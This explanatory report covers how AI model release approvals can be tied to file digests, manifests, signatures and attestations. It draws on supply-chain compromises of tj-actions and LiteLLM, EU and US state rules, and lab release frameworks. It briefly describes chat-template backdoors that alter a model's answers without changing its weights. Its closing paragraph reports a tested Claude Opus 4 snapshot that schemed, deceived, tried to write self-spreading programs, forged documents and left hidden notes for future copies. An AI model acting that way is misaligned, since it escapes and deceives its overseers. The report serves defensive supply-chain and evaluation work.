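# Binding approved AI model releases to fixed, verifiable identifiers

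## What an approval has to identify: files, names, digests and signatures

A release approval is a record in which an organisation names a version of a product and permits its use or public release. AI developers now approve models this way, usually after testing, as software companies have done with programs for decades. If the record identifies the model only as "version 1.0" and someone later assigns that label to different files, the approval will appear to cover files that nobody reviewed.

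Software engineers identify an approved file by its digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file's bytes. Any change to the bytes gives a different digest, so the approval covers only those bytes. Approvals are harder to fix to AI models, especially open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download. Publishers can reassign a model's name to new files, other people rebuild the files in smaller formats, and outsiders can seldom check which training run produced them.

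### What an open-weight release contains

A model release is a folder of files. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. A copy on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, has 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Almost all of that is weights, which Moonshot split into 96 files, or shards, most of them about 17 gigabytes each. Some of the other files, such as the licence, have no effect on how the model behaves. The release set is every file that does have an effect, which means the weights and the remaining files.

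Each shard holds part of the weights, so replacing even one shard produces a different model. The configuration file holds the dimensions and settings that software uses to assemble the weights into a working network. For example, each expert layer of Kimi K3 has 896 "experts" (blocks of weights), of which the model uses 16 for each piece of text. If the configuration file set that number to 8 instead of 16, the same weights would compute something different.

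The tokenizer converts text into numbered pieces, or tokens. A model's weights make sense only with the numbering used in training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that developers normally version and distribute the tokenizer and weights together for this reason. But one user reported on Hugging Face that Kimi K3's tokenizer still had seven entries, numbered from 163,840 upwards, that seemed to come from the previous generation, although the model's own vocabulary stops at 163,839. Text containing one of these old markers can turn into a number for which the model has no entry.

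An approval also has to identify the chat template. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The template is a program that turns a conversation (system instructions, user messages, earlier replies) into that sequence, and it runs every time someone uses the model. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared models with the template on and off and found that this change alone affects how a model describes itself. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed in eighteen models that an attacker can change a model's answers by altering the template, without changing the weights.

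Accidental errors in these files can also do serious damage. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running about 4,000 test requests on a downloaded copy of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The downloaded copy made 218 successful tool calls (well-formed requests to an outside program), compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Much of the trouble came from how the template and vLLM worked together. The text that reached the model ended before the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and an empty message was converted into a scrap of code. After Moonshot revised the template and the tokenizer's configuration file, the count rose to 971 (the results table in the same post has 1,007). Neither revision changed the weights. The model's name also stayed the same, so the post specifies the commit, a fixed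 point in the repository's history, after which the files work.

Generation settings govern how the software picks each next token. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and top-p excludes the least likely candidates. Kimi K3's file for these settings is 53 bytes long. Moonshot obtained its published scores at temperature 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. A generation settings file supplies only defaults, which whoever runs the model can override, so even a complete set of files does not determine every setting in use.

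Finally, many releases include custom code, which the user's machine loads and runs along with the weights. Kimi K3 has several such Python files, one of which does the job of the chat template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that Moonshot replaced the usual template file with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. A reviewer with a checklist of "weights, configuration, tokenizer, template" would have found no template and might have missed the Python file that replaced it. It's safer to include every file in the folder by default and justify each omission.

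### Names, tags and commits

A model's name does not reliably identify a set of files. The same files can appear under more than one name, as in a Hugging Face repository that consists of files copied from Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. One name can also cover different files over time. Moonshot's changelog for Kimi K2, reproduced by the model-hosting company FriendliAI, lists a new tokenizer implementation and a template fix on 15 July 2025, then another template change and a new default system prompt on 18 July. Someone who approved "Kimi K2" on 14 July and downloaded it again on 19 July would have received files they had not considered.

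A tag is a readable label, such as "v1.0" or "latest", that points to one version. It is more specific than a bare name, but the publisher can usually move it to another version. Looking up a tag therefore shows only the version it points to at that moment, which may differ from the version it pointed to last week.

A full commit identifier is firmer because nobody can move it to other contents. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a system for tracking versions of files, and Git computes each commit's identifier from the contents and history of the whole folder. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so it stores a short pointer with each file's digest and size instead. In the commit that uploaded a smaller Moonshot model to Hugging Face, each of the seven weight shards appears as a three-line pointer.

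The name "Kimi K3" can refer to different commits that behave differently. On Hugging Face, a reviewer tested a proposed change to the model's tokenizer configuration and found that chat formatting stopped with an error, while the same call worked on the main version. A commit identifier distinguishes the two versions, but it doesn't show who reviewed the snapshot. It also doesn't show whether an identical copy exists elsewhere, since the same files in another repository with a different history will normally have a different commit identifier.

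### Digests and manifests

A digest identifies a file by its contents, so it doesn't matter which repository the file came from. The most common hash function for this, SHA-256, takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Finding two different files with the same digest by brute force would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer. So if a downloaded file has the digest named in an approval, it is for all practical purposes the approved file.

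A digest can verify only a file's identity, not whether its contents are correct. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the hash of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, authenticates the file but gives no information about the process that produced it.

A digest also doesn't measure how much a change matters. One contributor on Hugging Face wrote a conventional template to stand in for Kimi K3's Python program, identifying the original by repository, commit and SHA-256 digest. The two files have unrelated digests, but their outputs matched byte for byte on all 24,000 randomly generated conversations and on 292 of 296 outputs from a fixed set of test cases. However, another user found that under one engine the new template failed on tool results until the contributor renamed a single field. An approval tied to digests will therefore reject harmless edits along with harmful ones, and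 somebody has to look at the edit to tell which it is.

A release of 118 files needs more than one digest, so a manifest lists each file with its digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection, because separate signatures on each file can become inconsistent and give users more to collect and check. Per-file digests let a computer process many large files in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can verify only those. The paper also recommends that the producer put the list into a canonical form, since the same files in another order would otherwise give a different result, and then compute one root digest that stands for the whole model in other documents. To verify the model, the user recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the list. This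 check can establish that the listed files are intact, but not that the list includes every file that matters.

### A three-file example

Heron-chat is a fictitious model that its publisher releases under the tag v1.0 with three files. The manifest is a text file of three lines, each with a digest and a file name, and hashing that text gives the manifest's own digest. After the publisher's review board approves the release, someone edits one character of the chat template, changing "==" (equal to) to "!=" (not equal to) in the line that picks out the system instructions. The template now puts ordinary messages where the instructions should go. The digests below are also fictitious and show only the first and last four characters.

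| | Approved release | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name and tag | heron-chat v1.0 | heron-chat v1.0 |
| weights.safetensors | 4be1…09d7 | 4be1…09d7 |
| config.json | a07c…5e12 | a07c…5e12 |
| chat_template.jinja | 91f3…c8aa | 2d6e…7b40 |
| Manifest | e55a…1f93 | 08bc…d2e6 |

The template's digest changes completely, although the file is the same length as before. This changes the template's line in the manifest, and therefore the manifest's digest. An approval of "heron-chat v1.0" appears to cover both columns, and so does one that gives the digest of the weights, even though the second looks far more rigorous. Only an approval that names e55a…1f93 excludes the edited release.

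Even that approval can miss an added file. Suppose someone adds a fourth file, generation_config.json, that sets a very high temperature. The manifest still has the digest e55a…1f93 and all three listed files still match, but the model now answers more erratically. The check catches this only if the verifier also rejects any file not listed in the manifest.

### Signatures, attestations and public logs

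Someone who tampers with heron-chat can compute new digests and publish a manifest that matches the altered files. A signature ties the manifest to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to compute the signature from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the private key from those exact bytes. The old signature fails on the edited manifest, and the tamperer cannot make a valid new one without the private key.

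Signing keys can leak, and many projects now use Sigstore, a free public signing service that spares the signer from keeping one. The signer logs in through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that a valid signature shows only that someone who authenticated with that identity made it at that time. The account might have been stolen, the signer might have had no authority to sign, or the artifact might be bad. Because a signature from the wrong employee is as valid as one from the head of the review board, verifiers need a policy on which identities may sign which artifacts.

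A signature on a manifest also does not show what the signer meant by it. An attestation does, because it is a signed statement about an artifact. In the common format from in-toto, an open-source project for securing software supply chains, the statement has a "subject", which lists artifacts by digest, and a "predicate", which holds the claim. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, subjects are "matched purely by digest" and their names are optional. A statement may list digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them counts, so the parties have to agree in advance which functions they accept.

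CoSAI sorts such claims by content: that the model has a given digest, that a given process made it from given inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. An approval can be a property claim whose predicate records that the review board cleared this digest for public release on a given day. A promotion gate, an automatic check between release stages, can then look for that claim. Whether the claim is true depends on whoever made it. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a tampered checkpoint whose attestations are all valid. In their view, attestation moves the problem of trust from the artifact to the attestor. That seems right, though there is at least a named party to hold responsible for a false claim.

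The last piece is a public append-only log, which anyone can add to but nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. Sigstore's log, Rekor, stores artifacts' hashes with their signatures and certificates. Rekor arranges the entries in a tree of hashes and periodically signs the top one, so altering an old entry would change every hash above it. Sigstore's *Security model* describes an entry as evidence that a piece of data existed before a certain time. A company that logs its approval on the day of release will therefore have trouble claiming later that it approved a different digest, or approved it earlier.

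Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* likens the log to a bulletin board where anyone can post, nobody can take a post down, and readers must judge what to believe. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to prepare a monitoring tool for general use. The tool notifies package maintainers of new signing events so that they can spot any they did not make.

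### Four questions for an approved release

An approval can come loose from the model in use at several points, and a different check applies at each.

1. Does the approval name an identifier? A digest or full commit identifier will do; a name or a movable tag will not.
2. Does the identifier fix every file? The digest of heron-chat's weights was exact and still let the altered template through.
3. Is the model in use the identified one? Someone has to compare the digests of the files that the machine actually loads, and a user who reaches a model only over the internet has no files to compare.
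4. Did the identified files come from the reviewed code, data and configuration? No digest can answer this, and an attestation answers it only as well as the attestor knows and tells the truth.

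## Software releases: moved tags and approvals tied to a digest

### The tj-actions compromise

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs automatically when a project's code changes, for example to test the code or publish a release. Developers assemble these jobs from small reusable programs called actions. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a proposed change would alter. To use it, developers write its name and a version, usually a tag such as v35, and GitHub looks up the tag every time the job runs.

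On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved the version tags of the changed-files GitHub action to malicious code. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, puts the time at 16:57:45 UTC and counts 361 tagged versions, all pointing to a single malicious commit, 0e58ed8. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, lists some of them, including v1.0.0, v5, v35.7.7-sec and v44.5.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), a Spanish copy of the official vulnerability record, gives the affected range as v1 to v45.0.7. A project that had selected an old version by its tag and never changed it therefore still received the malicious code.

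The malicious code searched the memory of the machine running the job for passwords and access keys, encoded any it found and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read on a public project. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, noticed the attack because its monitoring tool flagged a connection to an unexpected web address. The tag lookups appeared normal because GitHub correctly returned the commit each tag pointed to. According to Wiz's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (2025), the repository went offline at around 10:30 UTC the next day, about seventeen and a half hours after the tags moved.

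The attacker had gained access by moving a different tag three days earlier, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an investigation by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 11 March the attacker pointed the v1 tag of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, at malicious code for an hour and fifty minutes. The tj-actions project ran a job that depended on reviewdog's action, and the job leaked the access token of a bot that could change the repository. The attacker first used that token to target an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which told Unit 42 that it suffered no damage, and then used it to move all the tags. A later edition of the report, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, traces the campaign back to November 2024 and a third project, SpotBugs. Unit 42 also found that GitHub's audit log does not record tag changes for organisations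 on its free plan, so maintainers may have no audit record that a tag moved.

More than 23,000 repositories used the action, and OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's own advisory, counts them all as affected. Far fewer of them leaked secrets. The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, 614 that ran it in the relevant period and 218 that printed secrets, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Most of those secrets were short-lived tokens that expire when a job ends, as SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* notes. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked credentials, counted 1,104 job runs during the attack, of which 276 showed signs of the exploit. The true number could be higher because owners had already deleted the logs of 256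 runs.

### How pinned projects fared

Wiz found that projects pinning the action to a commit were unaffected unless they updated to the malicious commit during the attack. GitGuardian examined 85,000 edits to job files from the previous six months and found that only 30% pinned the action to a commit.

Some pinned projects did update to the malicious commit, because software updated them automatically. In the Hacker News discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, the maintainer of Renovate, a bot that proposes updates to outdated dependencies, wrote that the bot had begun proposing the malicious commit as it would any other new version. Some projects accept such proposals automatically. Another participant pointed to maven-lockfile, a tool for pinning dependencies, which had apparently accepted the malicious update this way.

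Projects pinned to the malicious commit also stayed exposed for longer, because someone had to edit their files. According to OSV's advisory, projects that used tags needed no changes once the maintainers had restored the tags. Pinning keeps a project on whatever version someone last accepted, so it protects the project only if someone reviews each update before accepting it.

A commit identifier also does not show that a project's maintainers accepted the commit. When someone copies a repository on GitHub (a "fork") and adds commits to the copy, GitHub also makes those commits reachable through the original repository's address. Unit 42 found that the malicious reviewdog commits came from a fork whose owner's account had since disappeared. Sources disagree about the tj-actions commit. Unit 42 describes it as merged through a genuine update proposal, while Renovate's maintainer, writing partly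 from memory, recalled a commit that belonged to no branch. Either way, an approver who sees a commit under a project's name should check that it is on a branch the maintainers control.

Dependencies have to be pinned too. An action can call another action by tag, as the link to reviewdog showed, so pinning the outer one doesn't stop the inner one from changing. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, therefore directed users of reviewdog's action to a commit, 3f401fe, in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025). Pinning every dependency is a large job in AI software. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems indirectly depended on 11,508 packages.

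### LiteLLM, twice

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the malware ran on installation and sent credentials and files to a remote server. According to LiteLLM, the packages were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI's records, which found that they were available for 46 minutes and downloaded 46,996 times. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not exclude the malicious versions.

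The attacker got in through Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy during its build, and a malicious copy stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers who compromised Trivy rewrote tags in the repository of its GitHub Action on 19 March to point to a malicious release. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also links the LiteLLM releases to that compromise. It is less clear that the moved tags themselves reached LiteLLM. Snyk reports that LiteLLM's build installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package installer, without a fixed version, but then attributes the theft to "the compromised action". Only the second route would involve the tags. It does seem well supported that LiteLLM's build installed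 Trivy without specifying a version and got a malicious one.

LiteLLM's existing versions did not change, unlike those of tj-actions, and the company found no signs of compromise in its previous 20 releases. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version was therefore safe. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a package containing a program and everything it needs to run) were also safe because its build pinned its dependencies, according to the company statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gave SHA-256 digests for the audited releases and announced a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates.

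Seven months later an attacker got into the release pipeline. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October the compromised pipeline pushed a malicious version, 1.107.0, to both PyPI and the Docker registry. Earlier versions were again safe. A digest published by the compromised pipeline would have matched the malware, and a signature would have verified too if the pipeline held the signing key. An approval adds protection here only if it comes from somewhere an intruder in the pipeline cannot reach.

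### From the build to the promotion gate

An organisation can take four steps to tie its approval to the bytes it deploys. Suppose the publisher of heron-chat, the fictitious model from the previous section, also makes heron-server, a program for running the model.

1. Build once. A build machine turns the source code at a fixed commit into one package, and every later stage uses that package. If the test team and the production team each built their own, the tests would cover one set of bytes and customers would run another.
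2. Compute the package's digest, say 7c2e…b914, as soon as the build ends.
3. Record the approval. After testing, the release manager signs an attestation that has 7c2e…b914 as its subject and permission to deploy to production as its claim.
4. Compare at deployment. The promotion gate works out the digest of whatever is about to run, looks for an approval of that digest from an authorised signer, and refuses the package if it finds none.

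If someone now moves the tag heron-server:2.3 to other files, the gate obtains a different digest and finds no approval. The gate should look up the tag only once and then deploy by digest, because if the production machine looked up the tag again when downloading, someone could move it between the check and the download. The gate would also refuse a new version that arrived the way LiteLLM 1.82.7 did, because nobody would have approved it.

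SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, standardises the evidence that such a gate can require. Its provenance attestation identifies the package by digest and records which service built it and from what inputs, normally including the source repository and commit. It can also list the dependencies the build fetched. The framework grades builds by how hard it would be to forge this record. At Build Level 1 the provenance only has to exist, and at Level 2 a hosted build service has to sign it. At Level 3 the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.

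Under the Level 3 rule, a scanner running as a build step in LiteLLM's first compromise might still have stolen the publishing token, but it could not have signed provenance for a package that the build service never made. This would have helped users only if their own gates required provenance.

Checking all this evidence at every deployment is slow, and some of it may be confidential. SLSA therefore defines a second document, the verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier reports the outcome so that others don't have to repeat the checks. It lists the package's digest, the verifier, the policy applied, the time, the result and the SLSA level. The gate for heron-server then only has to check that an accepted verifier signed the summary, that the digest matches and that the package passed. However, the gate doesn't check the underlying evidence, so it repeats any mistake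 the verifier made. A pass shows that a person approved the release only if the policy required that approval.

Google's Binary Authorization is a gate of this kind that cloud customers can use in production. It checks container images, the same kind of package as LiteLLM's Docker image, when someone deploys them to Google's hosting services. The customer writes a policy naming the parties that must attest to an image, such as a test team or a security team, and registers their public keys. Each attestation covers an image's digest, and if the policy requires attestations, a deployment must specify the image by digest, not by tag. Customers can start with a dry-run mode that logs violations but lets the images run. The policy can also exempt images by name or location. This is convenient for trusted system components but brings back the original weakness, because anyone who can put new files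 under an exempt name can bypass the gate.

A strict gate will eventually block an urgent repair. For these cases, Binary Authorization has an override called "breakglass". On Google's Kubernetes service, an engineer adds a special label to the workload, and on Cloud Run, the engineer supplies a written justification with the deployment. The image then runs despite failing the policy, and the audit log shows that someone used the override. To be useful afterwards, the log needs the digest of the image that ran, because a name like "the emergency fix" could refer to more than one image. Someone then has to approve that digest properly or take the image out of service, so that the override doesn't become a permanent way round the gate.

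### Source code and the built program

Reviewers usually read source code, but computers run what a build makes from it, and the two can differ. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* cites researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog who found that the malicious code of March 2026 was only in the packages on PyPI, never in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. Someone could have read all of the public source, rightly approved it, and still installed the malware.

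Provenance narrows this gap because the build service records which commit it used, but the user still has to trust the build service. A reproducible build lets others check that record, because anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same package, bit for bit. An outsider can rebuild the program and compare digests, and when several outsiders get the same result, it is hard for one compromised build machine to go unnoticed.

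Most software needs some work before it builds this way. Build tools often write the current time or the name of the working folder into their output, and they may process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Two untampered builds of the same source can then have different digests. Developers fix this by setting the recorded time to a constant, sorting the files and listing the exact version of every tool.

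Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages, has worked for over a decade to make its packages reproducible. By its 2023 release, more than nine in ten packages built identically in the project's tests on ordinary 64-bit PCs. To check whether a package can be reproduced, those tests build it twice under deliberately different conditions, such as the date and folder, and compare the results. To confirm that the copy on Debian's servers came from the published source, someone has to rebuild that copy with the original tool versions, which Debian records in a file for each build. Debian contributors now run this more demanding test as well.

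A successful rebuild would have exposed the altered LiteLLM packages but not the tj-actions attack, where the malicious code was in the source commit itself. Rebuilding therefore complements source code review but cannot replace it. It also cannot detect a malicious compiler if everyone who rebuilds the program uses the same one.

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish AI models from ordinary software, which people can inspect or regenerate from its source. People cannot work out a model's behaviour by looking at its weights, and repeating a training run does not normally produce the same weights.

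### A proposed gate for language models

A gate for models therefore has to work with weaker evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes one that organisations would apply before a model enters training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) or deployment. The paper divides the evidence into training claims, about how the model was made, and release claims, about how others can use it safely.

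The training claims cover the datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled from them. They also cover the training scripts, with their configuration and commits, and the software environment. Three more claims record the hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size and random seeds), the processor type and drivers, and the run itself, with its start and end times, a checksum of its logs and the digests of the files it produced. The developer signs each claim as an in-toto statement through Sigstore and ties it to the model's digest, so nobody can reuse it for a different model.

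The first release claim gives the model's name, version and digest. Others state whether the files are in a safe format, whether custom code comes with them, and what security scanners found. The developer also summarises basic test results and lists the permissions the model needs when running, such as network access. Neither group includes a claim that a named person or board approved the release, so an organisation using the scheme to enforce its own approvals would have to add one.

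The gate first checks formats and refuses unsafe loading methods. It then verifies any signatures and provenance, scans the files for malicious code and, if the organisation has monitoring tools, uses their data from when the model ran. Finally, it allows the model, blocks it or, if the evidence is insufficient, quarantines it for a person to examine. Each decision leaves a record for auditors. Quarantine is a sensible addition because Tan and colleagues do not assume that signed provenance will always be available, and a gate that could only allow or block would have to reject many harmless models or admit them unexamined.

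In their worked example, a team downloads a third party's checkpoint and tokenizer from a public site. The files are unsigned, and their format allows them to execute code as they load. The gate quarantines them and lists what is missing. If the team loads the files in an isolated test environment and sees, say, an unexpected network connection, the decision becomes "block". The publisher can repair the release by supplying provenance or by converting the files to a safer format. Conversion changes the bytes, however, so any approval or test result tied to the old digest would need renewing, as it would for a quantized copy.

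*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper with no experimental results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a malicious software package, harmful files collected from Hugging Face and models with deliberately planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. This measure is generous because a rule can fire for a reason unrelated to the attack. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model would score well but be impractical to use. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models and how often staff make exceptions to the policy, which will probably be a better guide to whether anyone could run such a gate every day. Backdoors are the hardest case because, as Tan and colleagues accept, scanning files cannot reliably find them.

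## What laws and laboratories require a release approval to name

A promotion gate works only if the approval names a digest, but the laws that now cover large AI models do not require a digest. In the EU, California, New York and Illinois, developers decide for themselves whether to release a general-purpose model. The law requires them to document what they release, but they can mostly identify it by a name and a date.

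### The EU's documentation form

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The required contents, listed in Annex XI of the Act, include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and training process and data, but not a digest.

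The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) followed in July 2025 with a more detailed list. Its transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which providers can fill in to meet their documentation duties. The form has a field for the model's name, defined as a "unique identifier", with Llama 3.1-405B as the example. Providers also list the names of the model's public versions. Kimi K2's changelog showed that a name like this can cover several different sets of files.

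Another field, "model authenticity", is for evidence showing where the model came from and that it is genuine. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or the URL endpoint (the web address through which other programs reach the model) if the provider runs it as a service. A hash would identify the exact files it covers, but the form doesn't specify which files those should be, so a provider could enter a hash of the weights alone. An endpoint is a much weaker identifier, because the provider can put a different model behind the same address.

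Providers can also avoid the field. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary, and even signatories have to supply the evidence only "where available". A strict regulator could argue that a hash is always available for a downloadable model, since anyone with the files can compute one, but the form's wording also allows a looser reading.

The form's columns show who receives each answer. Names and versions go to the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. The authenticity evidence goes only to the authorities, in confidence, and only when the AI Office requests it for a stated purpose. This seems the wrong way round, because the downstream company loads the files and could compare their digests. There is also little reason to keep a digest secret, since nobody can learn anything useful about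 the weights from it. Providers are still free to publish their digests.

The same weakness applies to modified models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to list the original, again by name and version, so an authority tracing a product back to an approved base model would be relying on a series of labels.

Many open-weight models are exempt from these duties. The Act doesn't require this documentation from a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. So many publishers of downloadable models don't have to fill in the hash field, even though it suits downloadable files best.

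### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. The bill doesn't require the report to include a digest, a version number or even the model's name, though a report would almost certainly give the name.

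Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include in their reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require them to record which checkpoint they assessed. A report could therefore comply fully without showing whether the tested files were the ones released.

SB 53 also doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework, which has to include how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also produce a report for substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they use.

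New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's list of report contents and also leaves developers to decide what counts as a substantial modification. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states are identical. One difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may add publication requirements by rule, so it could require digests without another law.

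Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the same report contents and leaves the same phrase undefined. It also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act doesn't require these files to include a digest, though it would be an obvious entry because a program cannot check a claim about a model without knowing which files the claim concerns.

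From 2028, the Illinois Act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor could ask for the digests of the model the developer assessed and the model it deployed and, if they differed, ask what had changed. The Act leaves audit methods to professional standards, so whether this check is done will depend on the auditor.

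All three states also have rules that indirectly affect how developers identify models. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk. A developer that presented one checkpoint's results as another's might break that rule, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Developers also have to report any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. To show that the weights were modified, a developer needs a record of the earlier weights, and a digest is the easiest one to keep.

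### Who approves a release

The largest developers wrote procedures for release decisions before these laws existed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic's version is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, quotes the procedure adopted in October 2024. After thorough testing, staff compiled a Capability Report that argued that the model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability and made recommendations about deployment. The report then went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separate steps for assessing a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

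In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that text with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now centres on Risk Reports and has sections on their scope and timing, contents, publication and external review. If a Risk Report covers several versions of a model, readers need an identifier for each to know which ones it concerns.

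OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) divides the evidence in a similar way. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model reaches a dangerous threshold, a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 editions) relies on a safety case, a written argument that the risks of a deployment are acceptable. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

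All these procedures approve a model together with its safeguards. For a hosted service, the safeguards can include filters on requests and answers, limits on who has access, and monitoring for misuse. An approval of the fictitious heron-chat as a hosted service would therefore need to include the digest of its manifest, e55a…1f93, and identifiers for the filter's files and settings. Otherwise the company could switch the filter off and still be running the "approved" model.

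Someone who downloads a model's open weights receives none of the protections on the developer's servers, so approval of a hosted service shouldn't carry over to a public release of the same files, even though every digest matches. The record has to state the kind of release as well as identify the files. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment.

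### Tested snapshots in system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. Models keep changing during the weeks of testing before release, so many of the results come from earlier snapshots of the model, called checkpoints.

OpenAI's December 2024 card for its o1 model is more precise than most. It names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. Outside testers and OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities used the first, while several of the standard safety tests used the second. OpenAI described the changes between them as small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. Readers can disagree with that judgement, but they can't check it because the two labels are internal names and the weights are private.

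Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, describes tests for catastrophic risks on six snapshots. One was an early version with little fine-tuning, two were "helpful-only" versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, two were release candidates, and one was the final model. Testing several snapshots gives some idea of how much the results change during development. It also makes labelling more important, since a score without a snapshot's name could belong to any of the six.

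The clearest example of a finding about a version that never shipped came in May 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published the finding in the model's system card. It attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it said it had largely fixed by release.

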